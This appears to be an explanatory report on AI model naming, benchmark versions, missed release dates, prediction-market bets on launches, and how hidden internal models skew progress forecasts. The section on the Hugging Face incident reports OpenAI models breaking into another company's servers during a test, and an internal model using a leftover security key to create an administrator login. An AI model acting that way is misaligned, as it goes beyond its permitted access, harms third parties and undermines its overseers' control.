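| FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1, low computing | 76% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, more computing | 88% (high setting) | 53% (medium setting) |

The settings in the two columns aren't equivalent, because every setting on sale used less computing than the preview. ARC Prize also tried the released model on its high setting, but the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. The two models' training also differed. OpenAI said that it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training but hadn't trained the released model directly on the puzzles. Wenda Zhou, who worked at OpenAI, said publicly that the company had made the released model cheaper to run and "more useful in general", according to Candid.Technology.

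None of this means OpenAI lied about o3. Chen had mentioned the heavy computing, and in December the company had published a lower score next to the higher one. But people who heard "o3 scored 25%" could not have known that OpenAI would later sell a different model under that name. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* concluded that readers should treat results from unpublished models with caution.

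### Llama 4 in the chatbot ranking

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and reported that one of them, Maverick, scored 1,417 on Chatbot Arena. That put it in second place, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But the score belonged to a version customised for Chatbot Arena's voters, and customers could download only the ordinary one. When the site ranked the ordinary version, it came 32nd, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked below several models that had been available for months, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

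Arena can adjust its scores for style, so that a model gains less from long and neatly formatted answers. The Decoder noted that the special version fell from second to fifth with this adjustment. Style therefore explained some of its success, though fifth is still far above 32nd.

Meta had disclosed that the entry was an "experimental chat version", and the word "Experimental" was in its label on the site, so a careful reader could have noticed. But Meta's conduct is harder to excuse than OpenAI's. Four months passed between the o3 preview and the release, and a model can change a lot in that time, whereas Meta advertised one version's score while giving people a different version. The company denied reports that it had artificially boosted the results, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that it had "fudged" them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly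 boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

### What companies disclose now

Companies have since become more explicit about versions. In the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic identifies the model used in each test and states that results come from the final version unless otherwise noted. OpenAI's month labels for GPT-5.6 Sol also help identify the version. Arena's rules now require a model listed openly before launch to match the released one.

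The same version can still produce very different scores, depending on how testers run it. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of puzzles, with a particularly powerful harness (the software and tools around a model), but 63% with the standard one. The 37-point difference is more than twice the drop in o3's FrontierMath score.

Forlini also found that OpenAI had changed several scores in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra after publishing it. The rate at which Astra made up facts went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI later said that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and that it might change the figure back. The problem with o3 was similar, but this time OpenAI was reporting on a model that had been on sale for weeks.

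OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points with the exact version, scaffold and test run. Its launch post said the scores were "the maximum at any effort". Such disclaimers help, but they can be easy to misread. For the August GPT-5.6 card, for example, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use, and its ability tests at the highest. A reader might assume that the safety results also apply at the highest setting. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on testing at Snorkel AI, would like companies that revise a score to report what they changed about the test.

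### The unnamed model in the Hugging Face incident

A missing name matters more when a model has done harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but couldn't tell which model was responsible until OpenAI came forward, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and described another model involved as "even more capable" and "pre-release".

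Outsiders could look up GPT-5.6 Sol's system card and try the model, but they could do neither for the unnamed model also involved in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's technical report identified the unnamed model as the main driver of the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI also changed how it described the unnamed model. It first called the model "pre-release", which suggests a product on its way to customers, but later said it "was never intended for public release", according to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*. The first description may just have been careless. If it was accurate, OpenAI had been testing a future product and then dropped it, which customers and investors would probably want to know.

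Without the model's name, outsiders can't connect the incident to anything else OpenAI has published about it. They can't tell whether earlier safety tests had shown any warning signs, or whether the model had already produced a result that OpenAI publicised. It could even be the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture, because the public descriptions seem to fit either one model or two.

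By September OpenAI had deactivated the unnamed model. A company can train several models from the same base and save many copies of each, so deactivating one doesn't show what happened to the others. Customers have no way to look up whether a later OpenAI product is closely related to the deactivated model.

OpenAI's 7 August notice ruled out one candidate, Astra, which was useful to anyone waiting for that model. The technical report of 26 August then revealed that another internal model from Astra's family had misbehaved in a separate test on one of the days of the incident. That model had found a security key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator login. The two statements can both be true, because a family contains several models and the Hugging Face break-in was only part of what went wrong. But the notice would have wrongly reassured a reader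 who took "Astra" to mean the whole family.

Officials can learn more than the public about which model OpenAI meant. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents, which may well contain the model's internal name. OpenAI could have helped the public follow the model by giving it a neutral label, as Anthropic did with Model 2, and using that label every time it mentioned the model. This would have revealed little to competitors.

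### How to match an announced model to a product

An outsider can use four kinds of evidence, starting with the strongest, to check whether a product is the same model as an earlier unnamed one.

1. *Company statements.* A clear statement from the company usually settles the question. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reported that the company credited GPT-5.6 Sol and timed the proof to the model's full release. Nobody had to guess.
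2. *System cards.* These may mention an earlier result or incident, or state that two names cover the same weights. It is important to check which version the company tested.
3. *Dates.* If a product was already on sale when a company announced a result from an unreleased model, it wasn't that model. Dates are good for ruling products out, but several later products may remain.
4. *Shared test scores.* These help only if both models took the same test under the same conditions. Even then, a close match is weak evidence. On a test with 100 questions, a model that gets half of them right on average will usually score anywhere from 40 to 60.

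A newer model can also score lower than an older one. Mythos 5, for example, scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview on the research test that thezvi reported.

### Which model disproved the unit distance conjecture?

OpenAI announced the unit distance result on 20 May 2026. It didn't name the model behind the result that month, and it doesn't seem to have linked the model to a product since. Its statements therefore don't support the obvious guess that the model would become GPT-5.6. If the model had become GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would have had a good reason to say so in July, when it was using another proof to promote Sol, so its silence is weak evidence against the match.

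OpenAI's safety documents suggest that the unit distance model and GPT-5.6 Sol are probably different versions. In July the company disclosed that its staff had only limited access to the unit distance model, and it released Sol to the public that month. A company is unlikely to restrict a model among its employees while selling the same version to everyone else. The two could still be closely related, perhaps with the same pretraining and different training afterwards.

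Going by dates alone, the unit distance model could be one of several, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began a limited release of the GPT-5.6 models in late June, about five weeks after the proof (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*), and GPT-6 Astra came later. On 3 August, after Sol's release, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* described the unit distance model as "not available to the public". That would rule out Sol if it was still true in August, but the article may have meant the situation in May.

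Test scores don't help outsiders identify the model. Testing a newer model on the unit distance problem would prove little, because the proof is now public and may have been in the newer model's training data. Outsiders can't compare the models' writing either, because Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the original output, only an edited version of the model's reasoning.

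The unit distance model therefore can't be reliably matched to a named model. It probably wasn't the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that customers received, but Sol or Astra could have been developed from it, or it could have been a separate experiment that never led to a product.

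## Release dates: what is promised, how long it takes, and the bets placed on it

In May 2026 Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it the following month. More than six months later, Google doesn't seem to have released the model.

It is easy to tell when an AI company has missed a release month it named, but most of what these companies say about timing is vaguer, and some of it would be true whatever happened.

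### What the usual phrases rule out

"Soon" sets no deadline, and "no plans to release" describes only a company's current intentions. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release Model 2, and it could change its mind at any time without having misled anyone.

In July 2025, Alexander Wei said OpenAI did not plan to release a model with Olympiad-level mathematical ability for "several months", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "many months". Both phrases are useful because they set a minimum wait, but neither gives a latest date. A named month or quarter does, so a company that misses one has clearly broken its promise.

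The table compares some of these phrases with what happened.

| What the company said | Model and date of the statement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Soon" | GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | Launched after 2 days; first ordinary subscribers after 3 |
| "Soon" | Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September 2026 | Available to everyone after 13 days |
| "Coming soon" | Gemini 3.5 Pro, on Google's website in September 2026 | No known release |
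| "Coming weeks" | Models like Mythos, 28 May 2026 | Claude Fable 5 after 12 days |
| "Next month" | Gemini 3.5 Pro, May 2026 | No known release |
| First quarter of 2026 | Grok 5, late 2025 | Still unreleased on 7 December 2026 |
| No plans to release | Model 2, August 2026 | No known release by 6 December 2026 |

The vague promises mostly turned out better than the precise ones, probably because companies make them when a model is closer to release. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Google's new flagship and said it was "rolling out soon", and OpenAI had already judged Astra's safeguards good enough when it said "soon". Both companies were nearly ready. By contrast, Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June while it was still working on the model. The "coming soon" on Google's website is an exception, but a company can leave an old label on a page without deciding anything.

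These seven statements are among the best known, so they can't show how often AI companies keep their promises in general.

### Elon Musk's dates for Grok 5

Grok 5 is an upcoming model from xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. At an investment conference on 14 November 2025, Musk said it would have 6 trillion parameters and gave it about a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work. According to the Chinese news report *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (凤凰网, 2026), the plan at the end of 2025 was to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026.

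Late in 2025, Grok 5 was supposedly a few months away. On 10 November 2026, Musk said it might take another two or three months. That would mean a release between about 10 January and 10 February 2027, more than nine months after the end of the original quarter.

EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that Musk said Grok 4.8, a smaller step before Grok 5, had taken longer partly because his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running models. A company has to do such a rewrite only once, so the next model could arrive faster. But Grok 4.8 had only just entered reinforcement learning on 10 November, and several versions of it were still in beta testing on 7 December.

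Musk's shorter forecasts have slipped too. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported on 9 June that xAI aimed to publicly release its new V9 model in mid-June. On 28 June, according to Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), Musk announced that Grok 4.5, which is based on V9, had entered private testing at two of his companies. He also said he planned to release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year.

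It is unclear which model the Grok 5 release dates refer to. In April Musk said that xAI's Colossus II data centre was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion. 凤凰网 notes that he didn't say which would become Grok 5. xAI could therefore meet a Grok 5 deadline by giving the name to whichever model was ready.

### How Gemini 3.5 Pro fell behind

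In *Gemini 3.5*, a post from its May developer conference, Google said its staff were already using 3.5 Pro and added, "we look forward to rolling it out next month". According to 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026), Business Insider reported in late June that Google had moved the target to July to collect more feedback from early testers.

By mid-July, people on social media were counting down to a launch of Gemini 3.5 Pro on the 17th. Posts gave the model a codename, "Cappuccino", and said it could take in 2 million tokens of text, according to 华尔街见闻's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*. On 16 July, Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule. According to a summary of the report in 凤凰网's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), Google had been trying to improve the model's programming ability, and had updated the training data in late June with disappointing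 results. Ten current and former employees described frustration inside the company. Google's spokesperson said it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners, and the quoted statement gave no new date.

Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 3.2% that day, or 4.43% according to 华尔街见闻. Both figures are smaller than the 5.25% average fall that Hendricks and Singhal found for product delays, though their figure covers many companies and Alphabet's is the low point of a single day.

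In August Google declined to discuss what would happen to 3.5 Pro but said it was training Gemini 4, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026). Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, cites a likely reason from the Wall Street Journal, that Google had discarded several candidates for 3.5 Pro because they weren't enough of an improvement over Flash, its line of smaller, faster models. Flash models need less computing power to modify, so several teams can test ideas on them at once. Google released four between May and early September, and each raised the standard 3.5 Pro had to meet. A late model has to compete with newer models than its maker planned for, including the maker's own, so a short delay can turn into a cancellation.

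Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and Kavukcuoglu wrote on 13 October that everyone could now use it. A customer who had been holding out for 3.5 Pro since May had by then waited nearly five months and got a different model. The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) states that Google had cancelled 3.5 Pro, but Google doesn't seem to have announced this itself, and outsiders can't tell whether a model is cancelled or just late until the company announces it.

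### Six release lags

The next table gives the release lag for four models that reached customers. It also includes two that aren't known to have been released by 6 December 2026.

| Model | First disclosure | General release | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Safety notice, 7 August 2026 | About 3 September 2026 | 27 |
| Claude Mythos | Leak, 26 March 2026 | As Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 75 |
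| o3 | Preview, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | Preview, 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 |
| Model 2 | Risk report, 14 August 2026 | None known | 114 so far |
| The research version of Claude | Research post, 10 August 2026 | None known | 118 so far |

Several rows involve a judgement. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September for selected organisations only, and the first ordinary subscribers got it a day later, so a count of 28 days would be just as reasonable. The leaked model, Mythos, never went on general sale, and Fable 5 is a later model of the same class. The version of o3 that OpenAI sold differed from the one it had previewed.

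The last row is the least certain, because the research version could be a Claude model that Anthropic has since released. It could also be Model 2, in which case the table counts one model twice.

### Counting the models that are still waiting

The median lag of the four released models is 96 days, halfway between 75 and 117. This probably understates how long announced models take to be released, because it excludes those that are still unreleased.

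Suppose companies announce ten models on the same day, then release five after one month and the other five after a year. Somebody who checks after three months and counts only the released models will find five, each with a lag of one month, and may conclude that a month is typical, because the slower five are not yet in the count.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure how long patients survive, because some patients are still alive when a study ends. They often use the *Kaplan–Meier method*, which keeps each patient in the count until the last day on which anybody checked. It works for models too. Start with 100% of the models unreleased. On each day when a release happens, multiply the share still unreleased by

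1 − d/n

where d is the number of models released that day and n is the number that were still unreleased, and still under observation, just before.

| Day | What happens | n | Share still unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Release of Astra | 6 | 100% × 5/6 = 83% |
| 75 | Release of Fable 5 | 5 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 114 | Last observation of Model 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 117 | Release of o3 | 3 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
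| 118 | Last observation of the research Claude | 2 | 44% |
| 298 | Release of Sora | 1 | 44% × 0 = 0% |

Model 2 leaves the count on day 114 without lowering the share of models still unreleased, because it was not released that day. It still affects the result because it was still unreleased after days 27 and 75. The median is the first day on which the share is half or less, which here is day 117, three weeks later than the median for released models alone.

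Six cases as different as a leaked language model and a video generator can only illustrate the method. One more case can change the answer completely. Gemini 3.5 Pro had gone about 200 days without a known release by 6 December. If it joins the table as a seventh model, 54% are still unreleased after day 117, and the median jumps to 298 days. The same jump happens if Mythos itself counts as unreleased. (Counting Model 2 and the research Claude as one model makes no difference to the median.)

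The method also assumes that a model still unreleased when last observed is as likely to come out later as any other model that has waited as long. This is clearly wrong for Model 2, which Anthropic didn't intend to release. The estimated share of models still unreleased falls to 0% only because the longest wait in the table ended in a release. If Anthropic never releases either of its two models, that share should level off at a third. A better analysis would treat a decision not to release as a separate outcome, but companies often don't disclose that decision.

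### How a bet on a release date works

People who want a forecast for one model often look at a prediction market instead, such as Polymarket or Kalshi. A typical release-date contract pays the buyer $1 if a named company releases a named model by a certain day, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the contract costs 60 cents. The buyer gains 40 cents if the model comes out in time and loses 60 cents if it doesn't, so the bet breaks even on average when the chance of release is 60%. A trader who thinks the chance is 75% expects to make 15 cents per contract and will buy, which pushes the price up, while a trader who thinks it is 40% will bet against the release and push the price down. The price therefore gives a rough probability that combines the traders' views, with more weight on those who bet more. The estimate is rough because traders pay fees and tie up their money until the deadline, and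 because a single large bet can move the price when few people are trading.

Contracts with different deadlines give more detail about when traders expect a release. Suppose a contract on a model's release by the end of September costs 20 cents, one for the end of October costs 45 cents and one for the end of December costs 80 cents. The differences between these prices imply a 25% chance of release in October and a 35% chance in November or December. The December price implies a 20% chance that the model comes out later or never. If October ends without a release, the December contract should fall by 16 cents to about 64 cents (35/55), even if the company has said nothing.

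### What counts as a release

Before these bets can be paid out, somebody has to decide whether the company released the model. The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how hard this can be. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's announcement of 3 September that the model was "rolling out today to a limited set of organizations" and would reach paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reports that customers on business plans and on the $100 and $200 monthly plans began to get it the next day, but those paying $20 had to wait longer. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reported that Altman apologised to subscribers who were still waiting.

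Both sides of a bet on a release by 3 September would have had a reasonable case unless the contract said whose access counted. One side could have cited that day's headlines, and the other could have replied that hardly any ordinary customers could use the model.

Early tests cause the opposite problem. In June, Business Insider's source said some people could already try Gemini 3.5 Pro through a Google programming tool and on LMArena, the model-comparison site. A contract that counted any public access might have paid out on a model that Google never launched.

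The outcome of a contract can also depend on the model's name. A trader might have correctly predicted that Google would release a new flagship in October and still have lost money on a contract that named Gemini 3.5 Pro. The price of a contract therefore reflects more than the chance that a model will be ready. If there is an 80% chance that a company launches its next big model in time, a 90% chance that it uses the expected name and a 95% chance that the judges accept the launch as a release, a contract that pays $1 is worth about 68 cents (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95).

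### Signs of inside trading

Outsiders who bet on a launch date have to interpret words like "soon", but hundreds of employees may know the planned day. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information calculated that four of the accounts together made more than $13,000.

Early in 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee over prediction market bets. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff in a message that the employee had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, according to a Wired story excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the person or describe the trades.

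Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see the bets made from each account, or *wallet*, but not who owns it. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched these records for suspicious bets on OpenAI events since March 2023. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, based on each wallet's age, trading history and the amount staked. Many of the positions were on the release dates of products such as Sora and GPT-5. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made over $16,000, and the wallet was never used to bet again.

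In the most striking case, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. They bet an average of nearly $24,000 each.

This is good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that 13 people leaked a secret. One person can open 13 wallets. A well-publicised launch also attracts new traders, and some of them will guess right. It would help to know how many new wallets bet on the wrong outcome in the same 40 hours, because if there were as many, the pattern would mean little. Some of the winners may also have relied on public traces. The dismissal is stronger evidence that insider trading happens, because OpenAI could check what its own employee knew, but it doesn't show that any of the 77 flagged positions belonged to that employee.

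### Do insiders make the prices better?

Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, has defended informed traders by saying that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market" (Gizmodo, *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*). Suppose a contract on a model launch costs 30 cents, which implies a 30% chance, and an employee knows that the launch is tomorrow. When the employee buys, the price rises towards $1, and everyone who looks at it learns that a launch is likely.

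Insider trading can make a price more accurate, but the public may not gain much from it. An insider makes more money by buying before the price rises, and so has a reason to hide the information for as long as possible. The browser bets also came only about 40 hours before the launch, which would have been almost no help to a customer choosing a supplier for the next year.

The insider's profit also comes from other traders. Suppose the true chance of a release is 50%, and 20% of traders are insiders who always bet correctly. The rest buy or sell at random. If the model is about to come out, 60% of orders will be to buy (the 20% from insiders and half of the other 80%). If it isn't, only 40% will be. A dealer who receives an order to buy should therefore raise the estimated chance of release from 50% to

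0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%

The dealer has to charge 60 cents to avoid losing money, and for the same reason will pay a seller only 40 cents. Ordinary traders now lose an average of 10 cents per trade. If half of all traders were insiders, ordinary traders would lose 25 cents per trade. Many would probably stop trading, and the market would lose whatever they knew. This matters most when a launch is still months away, because even employees may not know the date and the market depends on outsiders' judgement.

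Some insiders can also change the outcome of the bet. A manager can profit by betting against a September launch and then finding a reason to postpone it, or by betting on it and hurrying through the last safety tests. Even if insider trading improves the forecast, learning a launch date slightly early doesn't seem worth creating these incentives.

### The rules

By spring 2026, prediction markets were restricting insider trading, at least officially. Roberts (2026), in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*, reports that Polymarket published rules in late March forbidding trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by people who can influence the result. Kalshi had already fined a user for trading on inside information gained while working for the YouTube star MrBeast.

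American regulators took a similar position. At the end of March, the new head of enforcement at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees these markets, called it a "myth" that insider trading law doesn't apply to them and promised to prosecute cases where appropriate. But Roberts noted that Polymarket's main platform was offshore and, for the time being, outside American law. The company had bought a licensed American firm to return to the United States.

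An AI company's own policy can forbid more than these rules do. An engineer who knows a launch date but can't change it doesn't clearly fall under Polymarket's ban on people who shape the result, and might dispute whether information learned at work is "stolen". OpenAI forbids its employees to use confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. It can dismiss people who break this rule, but first it has to find out who owns the wallet used for the bet. In March Kalshi began blocking some people before they could bet, but only in certain politics and sports markets, so the blocks wouldn't have stopped an AI researcher from betting on a launch.

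## How unreleased models distort forecasts of AI progress

Many AI forecasters plot the scores of record-breaking models against time, draw a line through the points and extend it into the future. They nearly always use each model's release date, because outsiders rarely know when it first worked. If companies have better models than the newest one on the chart, the whole line puts scores later than companies reached them. If companies also hold models back for longer than they used to, the line is too flat, and the error grows the further the forecaster extends it.

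### How trend lines date a model

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures of AI ability. One, described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Another is the *time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half of the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The other two cover mathematics and a programming test that allows only five attempts.

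Epoch usually charts only models that were "state of the art on release", meaning that they beat every earlier release, and plots each one at its release date. METR has used the same rule. Epoch also prepared its data in three other ways to check that the results didn't depend on the rule.

- *Named releases* uses the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants.
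- *Daily max* gives each day the best score available on that day, so the chart looks like a staircase.
- *Daily interpolated* draws a straight line from each record to the next. Without this, a company that releases models more often can look as if it is progressing faster.

All four methods led to the same broad conclusion. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. But all four methods use release dates, so their agreement can't show whether unreleased models would change the conclusion.

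METR's newest capability results have the same limit, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Leaving out internal models can also distort comparisons between companies. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* notes that OpenAI seemed to dominate the time-horizon chart, and suggests this was partly because Anthropic and Google rarely released models that think for a long time.

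### What the gap does to the slope

Let L be the internal-public gap in months. The best released model today is as good as the best internal model was L months ago. If internal ability grows at a steady rate g, the best released score at time t is therefore

g(t − L) + a constant

and the slope of the public trend is

g(1 − L′)

where L′ is the rate at which the gap widens. If the gap is always three months, L′ is zero, and the public trend has the right slope but reaches every level three months late. If the gap is widening, the public trend is too flat. In the extreme case L′ = 1, companies release nothing better than before, and the public line is flat however fast they are progressing internally.

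Suppose, for illustration, that the gap grows from 3 months to 9 over two years. Then L′ = 6/24 = 0.25. If the public trend rises by 14 points a year, roughly the recent pace on Epoch's index, internal ability rises by 14/0.75, or about 18.7 points a year. In the table, the best internal model starts at 100 points.

| Month | Assumed gap | Best internal score | Best released score |
|---|---|---|---|
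| 0 | 3 months | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| 12 | 6 months | 118.7 | 109.3 |
| 24 | 9 months | 137.3 | 123.3 |

Suppose that some danger appears at about 165 points. At month 24, a forecaster who extends the public trend expects it in about 36 months, but the company will have such a model in about 18. Even if the forecaster learns that the gap is currently 9 months and subtracts it, the resulting forecast of 27 months is still 9 months too late, because the slope is wrong as well as the starting point.

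In practice, the gap can widen by up to a month each month between releases, and it drops when the company releases a better model. Estimating L′ therefore requires averaging over several releases, and outsiders seldom have the internal dates to do this.

### How large the gap has been

Most known cases come from companies' later statements or from leaks. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model in March 2023. It released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, about ten months after rumours about a project called Q* revealed an early form of the work.

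Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once wrote that the company had trained "Sonnet" nine to twelve months earlier. By then Anthropic had released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one about seven months earlier and the other about three, and Amodei didn't say which he meant. The gap between training and release could have been anywhere from two to nine months.

After Altman's "many months" remark about Olympiad-level mathematics in July 2025, a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, inferred that the upcoming GPT-5 might be significantly behind OpenAI's internal models.

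Some forecasters have estimated the gap between when a company has a model internally and when it releases that model. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Their forecast supported *AI 2027*, a widely read story about how AI might develop. Because they had extrapolated from public models, they subtracted the gap to estimate when a company would have such a system internally. Their median estimate of the gap was 1.2 months, with an 80% chance that it would be between 0.25 and 6 months.

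These figures were a judgement, and they hardly affected the result. When Lifland revised other parts of one of the models in May 2025, its median date moved from August 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 18 months, or 15 times the median gap.

The forecasters had also cited the gap between public and internal models as a reason to expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. The blogger titotal (2025) criticised this argument and much else in the forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the point about public and internal models, dropped the argument and paid titotal $500 for finding this and other mistakes. The forecast still subtracted the gap, which requires knowing only its size. The gap doesn't support the argument for faster growth, because a constant gap, or even one that widens steadily, doesn't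 make a straight trend bend upwards.

In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 essay by Buck and Anders on Redwood Research's blog, Buck imagined a crystal ball that showed everything he would know about AI some number of months from now. He guessed that the number would have to be 2.5 for the ball to be as useful to him as a job at a leading AI company. AI company staff he had asked gave a similar median answer, but he hadn't done a proper survey and said he wasn't very sure.

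The 2.5-month figure covers the value of everything insiders know, most of which isn't about test scores. Buck thought the most useful secrets were about how companies train models to be safe and how they deal with problems. He ranked knowledge of new models' abilities second and secret algorithms last. He also hears a lot of gossip from AI researchers, so inside knowledge would probably be more valuable to a forecaster with no friends in the industry.

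| Case or estimate | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 7 months | End of pretraining to release |
| o1 | About 10 months | First known form to release |
| Claude Mythos | About 3.5 months | First internal deployment to the release of Fable 5 |
| Lifland and Jurkovic | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | A judgement about the gap when superhuman coders arrive |
| Buck and Anders | 2.5 months | A judgement about the value of all inside information |

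A forecaster can't average the figures for GPT-4 and Mythos because they start at different stages of development. The GPT-4 figure starts at the end of pretraining, when the model still needed months of post-training and testing, so OpenAI didn't have a finished product for that whole period. The Mythos figure starts later, when staff were already using the model. It would be longer if counted from the end of pretraining, but Anthropic hasn't said when that was.

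### When the gap shrinks

Under the same formula, progress can also look too fast. If companies start to release models sooner after finishing them, L′ is negative, and the public trend is steeper than the internal one while the delay shrinks.

This could have happened in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its index had accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Buck and Anders think companies now release models fairly quickly, whereas OpenAI had held back GPT-4 and o1 for most of a year. Some of the apparent acceleration might therefore come from this change in release habits.

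The shrinking gap between development and release probably doesn't explain most of the 90% increase in the public trend's slope. Suppose the gap had been steady at 10 months and then shrank to 2 months over two years. L′ would be −8/24, or about −0.33, which makes the public trend 33% steeper than before. To produce the whole 90%, the gap would have had to shrink by almost 22 months in two years, and there is no sign that companies ever held back models for that long.

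### Best results and typical ones

A widening gap between released and unreleased models makes progress look slower than it is. Selective disclosure usually makes it look faster, because a forecaster who plots a company's showcase result, such as a proof, next to ordinary test scores is comparing a best result with an average.

The effect on forecasts again depends on whether the error is changing. If companies always choose settings that add two points to a score, every point on the chart is two points too high, but the slope is still right. If the advantage grows from zero to four points over two years, it adds two points a year to the slope, so real progress of 12 points a year looks like 14. This might hide a widening gap, but a forecaster would be unwise to count on two unknown errors cancelling out.

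Mythos Preview's scores are difficult to interpret. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model's jump in ability, considers whether Anthropic optimises more heavily for its own benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch's independent tests. It notes that Ramez Naam, with Claude's help, tried to convert Anthropic's figure to the public scale and got a less impressive result, but it didn't verify his method. It also suggests that the jump may have come partly from a larger model. In that case, progress might return to a slower pace, and this single result would be a poor basis for a new trend line.

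Companies choose how to word their findings as well as which scores to publish. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in a private version of the document, and that it considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate, but it gave a forecaster who had guessed 1.3 no reason to revise that guess.

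The missing detail also affected a judgement about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Which date a question counts

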